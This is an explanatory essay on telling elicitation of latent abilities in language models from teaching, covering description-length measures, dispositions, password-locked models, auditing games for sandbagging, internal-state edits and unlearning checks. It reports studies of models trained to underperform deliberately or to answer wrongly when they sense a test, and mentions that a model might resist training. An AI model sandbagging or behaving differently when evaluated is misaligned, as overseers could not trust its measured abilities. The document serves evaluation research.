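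Most training data also teach a model how to format its answers, which complicates the measurement. Suppose the required format initially adds 20 bits to the loss on each example and the answer adds 4, and that the model learns the format evenly over 10 examples and the answer evenly over 1,000. EDL per example is then about 10 bits for a training set of 10 examples, 1.2 for 100, 0.9 for 200 and 2.1 for 1,000. An evaluator who stopped at 200 would see EDL per example fall steadily and might report elicitation, although the model had learned only a fifth of the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer part of the output, or teaching the format separately first.

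In another toy model, a learner considers *m* rules equally likely, and a single example rules out all but one. The paper's proposition about this case assumes that exactly one rule predicts the answer the learner sees, and that exactly *m*/*k* of the rules predict each of the *k* possible answers. It concludes that the example adds log₂ *k* bits to EDL while performance improves by log₂ *m* bits. This is meant to show how a little information can resolve a much larger uncertainty.

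The two assumptions conflict with that purpose. If exactly one rule predicts the observed answer, *m*/*k* is 1, so there are as many rules as answers and log₂ *k* equals log₂ *m*. A yes-or-no question then allows only two rules, so a one-bit answer resolves one bit of uncertainty.

The proposition is still false if the second assumption is dropped. Donoway and colleagues say that in general one example can add at most the smaller of log₂ *k* and log₂ *m* to EDL. But suppose there are 1,024 rules and only one of them predicts "yes". The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so if "yes" is correct, sending it takes 10 bits, and the learner then knows the rule. EDL is 10 bits, although log₂ *k* is 1. Such surprises are rare, so averaged over both answers, the example supplies only about 0.011 bits. A yes-or-no answer can never supply more than one bit on average, so Donoway and colleagues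 are also wrong to write that the average information an answer gives about the rule can be far greater than the answer's own entropy, which is its average information content.

These mistakes don't affect the definition of EDL. A little information can achieve so much simply because the model reuses it on every question. Model A absorbed 4.8 bits once and saves 3.9 bits on each new question it answers.

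### From few bits to prior ability

The argument for prior ability is roughly that the trained model's skill takes many bits to specify, but training supplied only a few of them. The rest must therefore have been in the model's weights before training, so the model already had the skill, or most of it.

If each reply to the 400 Finnish letters is 75 tokens long, and the model's loss averages 2 bits per token during training and 1.9 afterwards, Alice's message is 60,000 bits long and EDL is 3,000 bits. A list of translations for 10,000 Finnish words, each chosen from 10,000 English ones, takes about 133,000 bits. The model absorbed enough information for about 225 of those words, without any grammar, so it could hardly have learned Finnish from the replies.

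The model might have learned some of this from the letters, though. Bob has all the questions (here, the letters) from the start, so EDL doesn't count any information in them. If the developer trains the model to predict the incoming letters as well as the replies, the evaluator should count the information in both.

The first step of the argument also needs checking, because some skills take very few bits to specify. The three-digit safe combination takes about ten, so a model that never knew it can learn it with a small EDL. Shortcuts cause the same problem. If the correct answer in a 16-option test is always the longest option, a model can learn to pick the longest option from a handful of examples, and its results will look like Model A's. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures how much better a model predicts, whether the improvement comes from understanding, memorising or exploiting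 a pattern. To exclude shortcuts, an evaluator has to choose test questions on which they fail.

The last step, from "most of the information was in the weights" to "the model had the skill", is the weakest. A model may know Finnish vocabulary, Finnish grammar and how to write polite letters in English, but never combine them. A few bits could then be enough to make it combine them. The two evaluators would still disagree about whether the model could already answer Finnish letters, but EDL narrows their dispute to whether having every part of a skill counts as having the skill.

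### Training a hundred numbers

Another way to limit the information is to train only a few of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, treats elicitation as fine-tuning under such a limit. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

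If each parameter occupies 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, however long the training lasts and whatever the data contain. The true amount is probably much lower. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would be 200 bits for 100 parameters. Their estimate comes from training models on lists of facts, so it is only a rough guide for 100 scattered parameters. Even so, nobody could fit a language or a branch of mathematics into a few hundred bits. The experimenters also chose the parameters at random, so the choice carried no information about the task.

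The result for 95 per cent of the gap is less decisive. At 2 bits each, 10,000 parameters could hold 20,000 bits, so training may have taught the model some of the ability.

It also matters whether the gap comes from failed attempts or from replies that never attempted the task. The base model described earlier attempted the task in only ten of 200 replies and succeeded in eight. If training a hundred parameters is enough to make it attempt the task in every reply, and it still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, its score rises from eight to 160. This could plausibly explain how so small a change has so large an effect, and it would mean the model had the ability all along. An evaluator could test this explanation by checking whether the share of attempts rises while success per attempt stays the same. Training the same number of parameters in a network with random weights, as in the earlier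 comparison, would also help.

Donoway and colleagues also summarise experiments from a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. When a model already had the ability, a few bits in a single example could sometimes unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. When the experimenters shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

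In the most informative experiment, the experimenters first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. A task that had previously looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes low EDL, because the experimenters supplied the knowledge themselves. It doesn't show that low EDL always means the model had the whole skill, since knowing half of it would presumably lower EDL too. The results agree with *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, which found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a deliberately hidden ability.

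The experiments also measured how much information an adapter can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. The teaching figure is not far from Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of storage capacity. By these figures, Model A would need between 48 and 480 trainable parameters and Model B at most about 1,950. Elicitation still needs the smaller adapter, but the difference in adapter size is much smaller than the difference in EDL. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these limits is an open question.

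### How much the training method matters

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. Suppose a developer trains Model A again with updates so small that its loss falls evenly from 4 bits to 0.1. Its EDL is now 1,950 bits, the same as Model B's, though the original model is unchanged. A high EDL can therefore result from inefficient training.

Developers can choose from many methods. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that fine-tuning for a particular dangerous task can optimise any part of the model, or something added to it, such as a learned prompt. *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the way the training data is written can also greatly affect how robustly a model learns. For example, when GPT-3.5 is fine-tuned to choose chess moves, the same information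 about the game so far can be given in standard chess notation or as a conversation in which the two players take turns.

Donoway and colleagues regard EDL's dependence on the training method as desirable, because methods differ in efficiency, and they advise keeping the method fixed in any comparison. That is right for comparing models, but for judging whether one model has a latent ability, it seems better to try several methods and report the lowest EDL at which the model reaches the required performance. If one method gets there with low EDL, a little information is enough. High EDL shows only that the method used a lot of information, so it is weak evidence that the ability was absent unless the evaluator has tried hard to lower it.

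When searching for the lowest EDL, the evaluator should allow only general training methods that anyone might use for any task, and should treat example answers built into a method as part of the data. Alice and Bob agree on the method before she sends anything, so EDL doesn't count the information it contains. Without this restriction, the method could be to copy in the weights of a model that can already do the task, and EDL would not count the information in those weights.

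### Learning from its own search

A model can also learn things that nobody told it. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and became stronger than any human player by playing a vast number of games against itself. A network with random weights can't play chess, so this wasn't elicitation, although it looks like it if we count only the information that people supplied. The skill came from computation, much as a mathematician can know a few axioms and still need years to prove what follows from them.

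Language models that train by reinforcement learning are in a similar position. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a checker marks each attempt as right or wrong, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, so 10,000 verdicts supply about 114 bits. But the model has also written 10,000 chains of reasoning, and training on the successful ones may teach it methods it rarely or never used before. If the model can run the checker itself, as it can with the rules of chess, the verdicts contain no outside information.

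Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning will need further work. The objection has less force in the supervised case, where a short run on a few examples leaves little opportunity for search. It still applies, because EDL doesn't depend on the number of passes through the data, and a model that goes over the same hundred examples thousands of times might work out something that it wouldn't in one pass. An evaluator should therefore report how much computation the training used as well as the number of bits.

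Counting trained parameters is a better defence. A model has to store whatever it discovers through its own search in the parameters that training can change. AlphaZero's training could change its whole network. If a model improves when training can change only 100 parameters, at 16 bits each, then the difference from the original model is at most 1,600 bits, whether the improvement came from a dataset or from a million games.

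### How few bits is few?

Donoway and colleagues don't specify how many bits of EDL separate elicitation from teaching. A single threshold probably wouldn't work for all tasks, since ten bits are enough to specify a three-digit combination but far too few to teach a model Finnish.

*From Style to Facts* argues that the contrast between customising a model for a task and giving it new knowledge is "a distinction without a difference". Its experiments fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on datasets that ranged between the two. How well fine-tuning worked depended on more concrete properties of the data, such as whether they were written as questions and answers or as articles, and whether they contained numbers or categories. This is a good reason not to classify every training run as one or the other. But a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, and the difference between 4.8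 bits and 1,950 bits for the same improvement doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

For someone worried about misuse, the amount of information a model needs may matter more than whether its ability counts as latent. If the evaluator wants a verdict, she can measure EDL for the same task on a network with random weights, a model that knows the components of the skill, and a model that certainly has the whole skill, then see which one the model being tested most resembles. The comparison depends on how well she knows those other models, and the surest way to know them well is to build them.

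## Blocked abilities and tests on models that hide a known ability

Researchers can give a model an ability, stop it from showing that ability, and then check whether training brings it back. Teams have run such experiments since 2024, and they are the closest this subject has to a test with a known answer. Interpreting the results requires understanding how something can have an ability without showing it, or show an ability it didn't have a moment earlier. Philosophers worked out much of this using examples such as fragile glasses and electrical wires.

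### The packed glass and the wire

Philosophers call a tendency such as fragility a disposition. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this account, but it has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems just as fragile as before. The packing is a mask, which means it blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking without changing the glass itself.

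C. B. Martin published another counterexample in 1994, in which a device makes a dead wire live just before a conductor touches it. The device is a fink, because it changes the disposition at the moment that would test it. It can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead just before contact. That wire is live now, although it would not conduct if a conductor touched it.

The claim that a model would succeed at a task if someone trained it can be true whether or not the model already has the ability. If the model fails because it refuses, training may remove the block, like unpacking the glass. If it fails because it knows no Finnish, training on 40 million letters may create the ability during the test, like Martin's device. The evaluator sees the same rise in the score in both cases. Training can also damage a model, like the device in reverse, and then the claim is false even though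 the model had the ability. The evaluator therefore can't tell from either result whether the model had the ability before training.

Lewis proposed a revised account in 1997. On his account, an object has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) that would, together with the test, cause the response if someone applied the test and the object kept the property for long enough. A live wire with the reverse device counts as live because it would conduct if it kept its free electrons. The dead wire has no such property, so it counts as dead.

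This is hard to apply to a model because training changes the weights. If the property is the whole set of weights, the model can't keep it through training, and the evaluator can only ask how the unchanged model responds to prompts. She could instead pick out the part of the network that handles Finnish and ask whether the trained model succeeds by using that part. But a model that already had the grammar and learned the vocabulary in training would pass this test too. Lewis's full definition is stricter, because the retained property must include everything in the object that helps cause the response. Hardly any fine-tuned model would meet that definition, since training has changed some of the weights that produce its answers.

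Lewis's repair doesn't handle masks either, because the packed glass would keep its structure under the blow and still not break. He suggested saying, more specifically, that the packed glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it without the packing. Sungho Choi objects that this fits poorly with Lewis's own view that dispositions are intrinsic, because an exact duplicate of the glass, standing unpacked on a table, surely is disposed to break. Models are easy to duplicate exactly. A company can run two copies of the same file, one of them behind a filter that deletes harmful text. It would be strange to say that the identical weights differ in ability.

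### A mask inside the weights

A filter is outside the model, as packing is outside the glass it protects, but a developer trains refusal into the model's weights. Philosophers dispute whether a mask can be part of the thing that has the disposition. Lauren Ashwell and Randolph Clarke hold that it can, but Choi disagrees.

One argument for Choi's view is that the packed glass persuades us only because we can unpack it and find it unchanged. Toughened glass survives a blow because of stresses that the manufacturer creates in its surface. Those stresses are part of the glass, and people call it tough rather than fragile with a mask. On the other side, a fluent speaker of Finnish may be so afraid of making mistakes that she never speaks it. Her fear is as much a part of her as her Finnish, but she hasn't lost her Finnish.

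If Ashwell and Clarke are right, a model that refuses to write something may still be able to write it, and training that stops the refusal reveals an ability the model already had. If Choi is right, the refusing model can't write it when asked. At most, it has the more specific disposition to write it if someone removed the refusal, and training produces a different model with an ability the first one lacked. On Choi's view, Harding and Sharadin's imagined model, which no prompt can get to attempt hate speech, would be unable to produce any.

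The two sides could agree about everything the model would do after every possible training run, so their dispute is partly about words. The wording matters when a developer announces that its model can't do something dangerous, because on Choi's view the announcement could be true even if a short training run would make the model dangerous. A reader who wants to know what could happen if the weights were stolen needs to know about the more specific disposition.

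That specific disposition also needs a restriction, because any model would answer Finnish letters if someone removed everything that stops it, including its ignorance of Finnish. Choi therefore needs to say which removals leave the skill itself unchanged, and Ashwell and Clarke need to say which internal obstacles are masks and which are just the lack of the ability. These are nearly the same question, and for models it is partly empirical. If a very small change restores the performance, including on subjects unrelated to the change, the rest of the network probably already had what it needed to do the task.

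### Locking a model with a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, published in 2024, set the pattern for later experiments. Greenblatt, Roger and their colleagues wanted to know when fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting doesn't. They had few natural examples to study, so they created artificial ones.

They began with a capable model, such as a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek that was good at programming, and a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B. They trained the capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model's answers when it didn't. Most prompts without the password contained another phrase in its place, so the model had to learn the right one. The resulting model looked weak to anyone who didn't know the password.

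In the study, a model has an ability if it shows that ability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, for example, but can't include a French dictionary. A password contains no information about programming, and using it doesn't change the weights. So when the locked model writes good programs with the password, the ability must come from the existing weights, and no fink is involved. The obstacle is also in the weights, which makes it about as close as anyone has come to an intrinsic mask that everyone can inspect, although Choi could reply that the model is disposed to succeed only when it gets the password.

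The team then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, mostly by fine-tuning on good answers from another source, such as GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On programming and mathematics, 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. Recovering performance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred demonstrations.

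That difference is smaller when measured in information. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits on average, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A single 300-token program also carries 600 bits if each token carries two bits given the locked model's predictions. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly explain that each long answer is more informative and harder to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but worse than it did with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. It also fell short of its performance with the password when explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, because the demonstrations were good but in a style it couldn't easily imitate. An evaluator who trains a new model on an older model's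 answers may therefore underestimate the new one. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

### What carries over to other subjects

If demonstrations in one subject restore performance in another, they can't have taught the second subject. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. Training on one category or difficulty level of mathematics almost completely restored performance on the others. Programming demonstrations also helped restore performance in mathematics, and mathematics demonstrations helped restore performance in programming. Recovery on the general-knowledge test varied by subject. Much of this held even when each domain had its own password, though those locks were less clean to begin with.

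But the demonstrations had to come from a domain in which the model was underperforming. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later found this limit using two locked models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and a demonstration of a science question raised its score on computer-security puzzles by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the security puzzles. Training it on a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but didn't improve its security score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and Bloom report that training a model on one task often helped on others if the model had been underperforming on the first, but generally didn't otherwise.

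A lack of transfer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless questions from a neighbouring subject, to avoid using dangerous material, could miss an ability that is blocked only for that material.

A check that Greenblatt and colleagues ran in 2024 raises a problem for the whole approach. They fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models were already producing. This should have changed nothing, but scores rose slightly on two of four tasks. The answers can't have taught the models to do better than the answers themselves, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that some of these locks were fragile.

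### When nobody can supply good answers

For some tasks, people can't write a good demonstration but can tell whether an answer is right. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for this case. In one version, they had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. They also used a method in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

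Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults in code. They did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves a problem, because there were almost no correct answers to reward. When the experimenters locked a model into producing random tokens, its outputs contained nothing useful to reinforce. Training on a few demonstrations of middling quality before the reinforcement learning often fixed this, because the model then succeeded some of the time. A failed run without such demonstrations is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

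### Opening the lock without training

When a model can do a task after further training, it is always possible that the training taught it part of the ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone and editing the model's internal state as it runs. (Sandbagging usually means underperforming in a test despite having the ability.) They compared a locked model's internal states with and without the password and found, at each layer, the direction in which the two differed most clearly on average. Then they ran the model without the password and, at only a few layers, set the internal state's position along that direction to the value it has when the password is present.

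In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice science questions, about as much as fine-tuning recovers. An edit in a random direction recovered none of it. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right direction.

The edit is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. A direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also unlocked answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the state about 60 per cent of the way to its unlocked value, and then rose steeply. It looks very much as if the scientific knowledge was masked, meaning that the model had it all along and something like a switch controlled whether the model used it.

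An evaluator could rarely repeat this exactly, because she wouldn't have the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that anyone who knows the password doesn't need an elicitation method. Its method supplies the opening of the model's answer, which brings back part of the hidden ability, and uses the resulting internal states in place of those the password would produce.

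The edits also didn't work everywhere. Le and colleagues tried them on three locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of elicitation methods, and recovered 99 and 94 per cent of the gap on two of them but only 44 per cent on the third. On programming, the edits worked for models specialised in code but were fragile on a general-purpose one. They failed completely against another method of locking.

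### Training models that hide nothing

All these experiments begin with a model that has a hidden ability. An evaluator doesn't know whether her model has one, so she also needs to know what the same training does to a model with nothing to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It reports the results of an exercise that the AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

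One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were locked, and the other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were not. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, with 300 extra layers that did nothing. A second team had to work out which ones were locked. It classified one of the five correctly without any training, and two after it got permission to train them.

The second team's best method was to fine-tune each model on a single correct solution to a task from the test, written by a stronger model. It kept whichever saved version then scored highest. Afterwards, the organisers completed the runs that the team had had no time for. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with the untouched Llama models included for comparison:

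| Model | Task | Locked on this task? | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Reasoning | Yes | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar | Science | Yes | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Cedar | Security | Yes | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Oak | Security | Yes | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Security | No | 57 | 63 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | No | 61 | 71 | – |
| Baobab | Science | No | 55 | 65 | – |
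| Yew | Science | No | 26 | 35 | – |
| Baobab | Tic-tac-toe | No | 28 | 98 | – |
| Maple | Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 | 59 | – |

One demonstration fully restored both locked models. But it also raised the scores of models that were not hiding an ability, by around 10 points in several cases and by much more at tic-tac-toe. The second team saw Baobab gain 10 points on the science questions and continued to believe, wrongly, that it was underperforming on purpose.

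Part of the smaller gains probably comes from how evaluators choose a version. An evaluator who tests several versions on a couple of hundred questions and keeps the best will tend to keep one that scored well partly by luck. This could plausibly add a few points but is unlikely to add ten.

Tic-tac-toe needs a different explanation, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man nearby hates the sound and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile, because it wouldn't break in the standard way. Similarly, a model that has copied one winning sequence would beat this opponent, but it may be hopeless against one that varies its moves. Copying may not explain all of the gain,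 since an example also helped Maple to enter its moves in the correct format.

Baobab's gain in science probably has a different explanation. The test covers difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and one worked solution can't have taught Baobab enough to answer another tenth of them. More likely, it already knew enough and the demonstration improved how it went about answering. If so, the second team was wrong to infer sandbagging, because nobody had made Baobab underperform, but it could correctly have inferred that Baobab had some ability its first score didn't show. A rise after training can be good evidence of a latent ability even when there was no sandbagging, though the rise at tic-tac-toe may not be evidence of either.

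### How much of the rise was hidden

Oak scored 13 points higher on security with the password than without it, but one demonstration raised its score by 36 points. Taylor and colleagues warn that the larger rise could give a misleading idea of how much Oak was underperforming.

The other scores help explain the difference. Llama 3.3 70B, which the first team used to make Oak, scored between 56 and 57 per cent on this task, well above Oak's 41 with the password. Making the lock had evidently lowered Oak's score in a way the password didn't fully reverse. The demonstration then raised Oak to 64, almost exactly where it took the original Llama model. So of the 36 points, the password restored about 13, about 15 were lost when the first team made Oak, and the remaining 8 are close to what the training adds to a model that was never locked.

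The password also isn't a perfect measure of a locked model's abilities. The 15 missing points came back after one demonstration, so Oak probably still had most of that ability, even though no prompt anyone tried revealed it. The organisers had the same difficulty with Baobab and Maple, whose scores on the security puzzles had dropped by 11 and 13 points during their preparation. Although the organisers had built both models themselves, they had no reliable way to tell whether the models had lost the ability or had learned to underperform, so they left those two results out of the game.

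A sensible correction would be to compare the rise with the rise in a similar unlocked model, as the last column of Hewitt and Liang's probing results compares real tags with random ones. Except on tic-tac-toe, every model that was holding back at least 5 points on a task gained 17 or more, and no unlocked model gained more than 10. A cut-off of 15 points would have separated the two groups perfectly, but that cut-off is chosen after seeing the results, and both locked models came from the same original. The correction also depends on which unlocked model is used. On the reasoning task, one demonstration added 10 points to the small Llama model and only 2 to the large one. The second team could use only the small one, and an evaluator with a new model usually has no equally strong model that she knows isn't hiding an ability.

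Taylor and colleagues conclude that, for now, it may be more practical to remove underperformance than to detect it. If one demonstration restores a locked model's performance and doesn't harm an ordinary one, a developer can train both and record the higher scores. This is useful for finding out how dangerous a model could be after a little training, but it doesn't show which abilities the model had before that training.

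Some training can also lower scores. The second team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had brought out hidden abilities in earlier studies. The refusals quickly disappeared, but performance on most tasks fell, including for the locked models. Someone using only this method might have concluded that Cedar and Oak had no hidden abilities.

### How natural the locks are

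Most abilities that people want to find in a model aren't behind a password. A base model may continue a letter instead of replying to it, or give worse answers to people who say they have little education. There are reasons to expect password-locked abilities to be easier to bring out than the abilities hidden in these cases.

To make a locked model, the experimenters train it to give strong answers whenever the password is present. The model therefore practises the hidden skill during the training that hides it, and only has to learn when to use it. A model that has read a lot of Finnish but never answered a letter in it has not had this kind of practice. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that abilities in ordinary models may be less "salient", and that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate ones.

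The lock is also added after the model has been trained. To test whether that matters, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that were locked after training. The number of examples was still small, but the networks had only 18 million weights and the task was applying simple functions to four digits.

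Le and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They used reinforcement learning to make a model answer wrongly whenever the text suggested that it was taking a test. The wording of these hints varied, so there was no fixed password for the model to recognise. It got 85 per cent of questions right without a hint and 4 per cent with one, and their edit recovered 99 per cent of the difference. This is encouraging, but they also found that prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each hide an ability along a different internal direction, and an edit for one didn't work for another. A method that recovers abilities hidden in one way may therefore fail on those hidden in other ways, and an ability that has never been used may not be hidden in any similar way.

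Taylor and Bloom think that real cases might be easier to detect than their models, because a model that had to work out when to underperform might do so in its written reasoning. They also think that a real model's hidden ability might be harder to elicit. A more capable model might also resist the training itself, which none of these experiments tests.

Even if the locks were perfectly realistic, tests on locked models would show only that a model with a hidden ability nearly always succeeds after a little training on good demonstrations. An evaluator also needs to know how often a model without the ability would succeed after the same training. Researchers can't measure this with the unlocked models in the AI Security Institute's exercise, because most of those models probably had some of the ability already. They need models that they know lack it.

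## Tests on models that never learned an ability or had it removed

Researchers can be confident that a model lacks an ability when they control everything it has learned from. Suppose they pretrain a model on plenty of English and no Finnish, then fine-tune it on the evaluators' 400 Finnish letters. If this model also writes acceptable replies to 170 of 200 new letters, the original base model's identical result is no evidence that it knew Finnish before fine-tuning.

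The most useful controls are models that lack one ability but have most of the related ones. Unlike a network with random weights, such a model would at least be able to recognize letters.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, made such comparisons using networks small enough to examine in detail. They pretrained their main network, which had about three million weights, on strings of the letters a, b and c to do several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurred. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

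Networks that saw only one b-counting example in every thousand pretraining examples tended to take this shortcut. They did well on new strings with the same pattern but badly on strings without it. They learned to count b's properly only if the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was high enough and some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

These networks also seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. But when Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the networks could count a's again and became worse at the new task. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had left the old ability in place and added a small, localized "wrapper" that changed its output.

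Deleting the neurons is unlikely to have created the ability. The researchers used correct answers to the old task to choose which neurons to delete, but choosing 15 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons conveys at most about 160 bits. Probes also found the number of a's in the fine-tuned networks' internal states, at much the same layers as in the original, though the probes found less in networks that took the shortcut at the higher learning rate.

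Jain and colleagues then trained the networks to count a's again, and gave the same training to a control that had learned to count only b's. The control needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate. The other networks needed between 100 and 1,000 steps if they had practised with b's in pretraining, and about 3,000 if they hardly had. Networks trained to miscount a's recovered about as fast.

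This is a demanding control, since a network that can count b's has most of what it needs to count a's. The control did learn to count a's, so fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as uncover one. An evaluator who saw a network count perfectly after 1,000 steps could infer that it had learned to count a's before fine-tuning, but if it took 5,000 steps, she couldn't tell. A network that takes 3,000 steps is harder to judge, because the control isn't much slower.

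Jain and colleagues found something similar in language models with 91 million weights, which they pretrained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on stories that all had twists. The control had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. The table gives the percentage of each model's stories that contained a twist, for the method that suppressed twists most:

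| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models start with equal scores and finish with nearly equal scores, but the control takes longer to get there. The percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44 and 31 per cent is two stories. The other measure is how well the models predict the text of stories with twists, and it is probably more reliable. On that measure, the suppressed models improved within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

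### Abilities that appear before ordinary prompts reach them

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for hidden abilities in models that were still learning. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. At intervals they tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which none of the training pictures showed.

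With an ordinary prompt, some of the five models could do this after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never managed it. Park and colleagues also tried two interventions. In one, they added or subtracted the part of the model's internal state that corresponded to a particular colour or size. In the other, they asked for a stronger blue than usual. Both interventions began to work at about 6,000 steps in all five models.

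This is persuasive because the interventions fail on earlier versions of each model, which serve as controls that lack the ability. The interventions therefore can't be supplying the small blue circle themselves. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier versions of the same model, and the combination began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions did. The later training seems mostly to have connected ordinary prompts to something the models could already draw.

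Whether the ability was hidden depends on which prompts count. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the models could already draw small blue circles at 6,000 steps, because asking for a stronger blue is only a different prompt. By contrast, a model that Park and colleagues trained on celebrity portraits never drew women with hats when prompted, even after two million steps, but interventions on its internal state produced them from around 500,000 steps.

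Both papers date from 2024, and their networks were tiny even by that year's standards. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests a related hypothesis on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The hypothesis is that a model has some internal measure of whether it knows an answer before anyone trains it to report that measure.

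In one of the study's tasks, the model states how confident it is, and experimenters compare this with its uncertainty between the options when it answers the question. The pretrained model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and after further fine-tuning with an adapter. In another task, the model either answers a question or delegates it. Training on this task also improved the model's stated confidence, although the training labels recorded only which of the two to do. Altering the relevant directions in the model's internal state changed its stated confidence but mostly didn't affect its accuracy.

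This is good evidence that training used a signal the model already had. It is less clear-cut than the evidence from the small blue circles, because the model already showed some of the ability before training. The internal states from which the model reports its confidence also contained more information about its uncertainty after training, so training may have improved the ability as well as exposing it.

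### Training on some removed facts and testing on others

Developers can use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If the model then relearns the material quickly, the unlearning probably hid the knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that nobody has a reliable baseline for how fast relearning must be to count as quick. Jain and colleagues could build a comparison network that had never been trained to count a's, but an evaluator has no copy of Llama 3 trained without text about the twentieth century.

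Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by choosing facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They apply unlearning to all of the facts, then train the model on some and test it on the rest. If its accuracy on the untaught facts rises well above guessing, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

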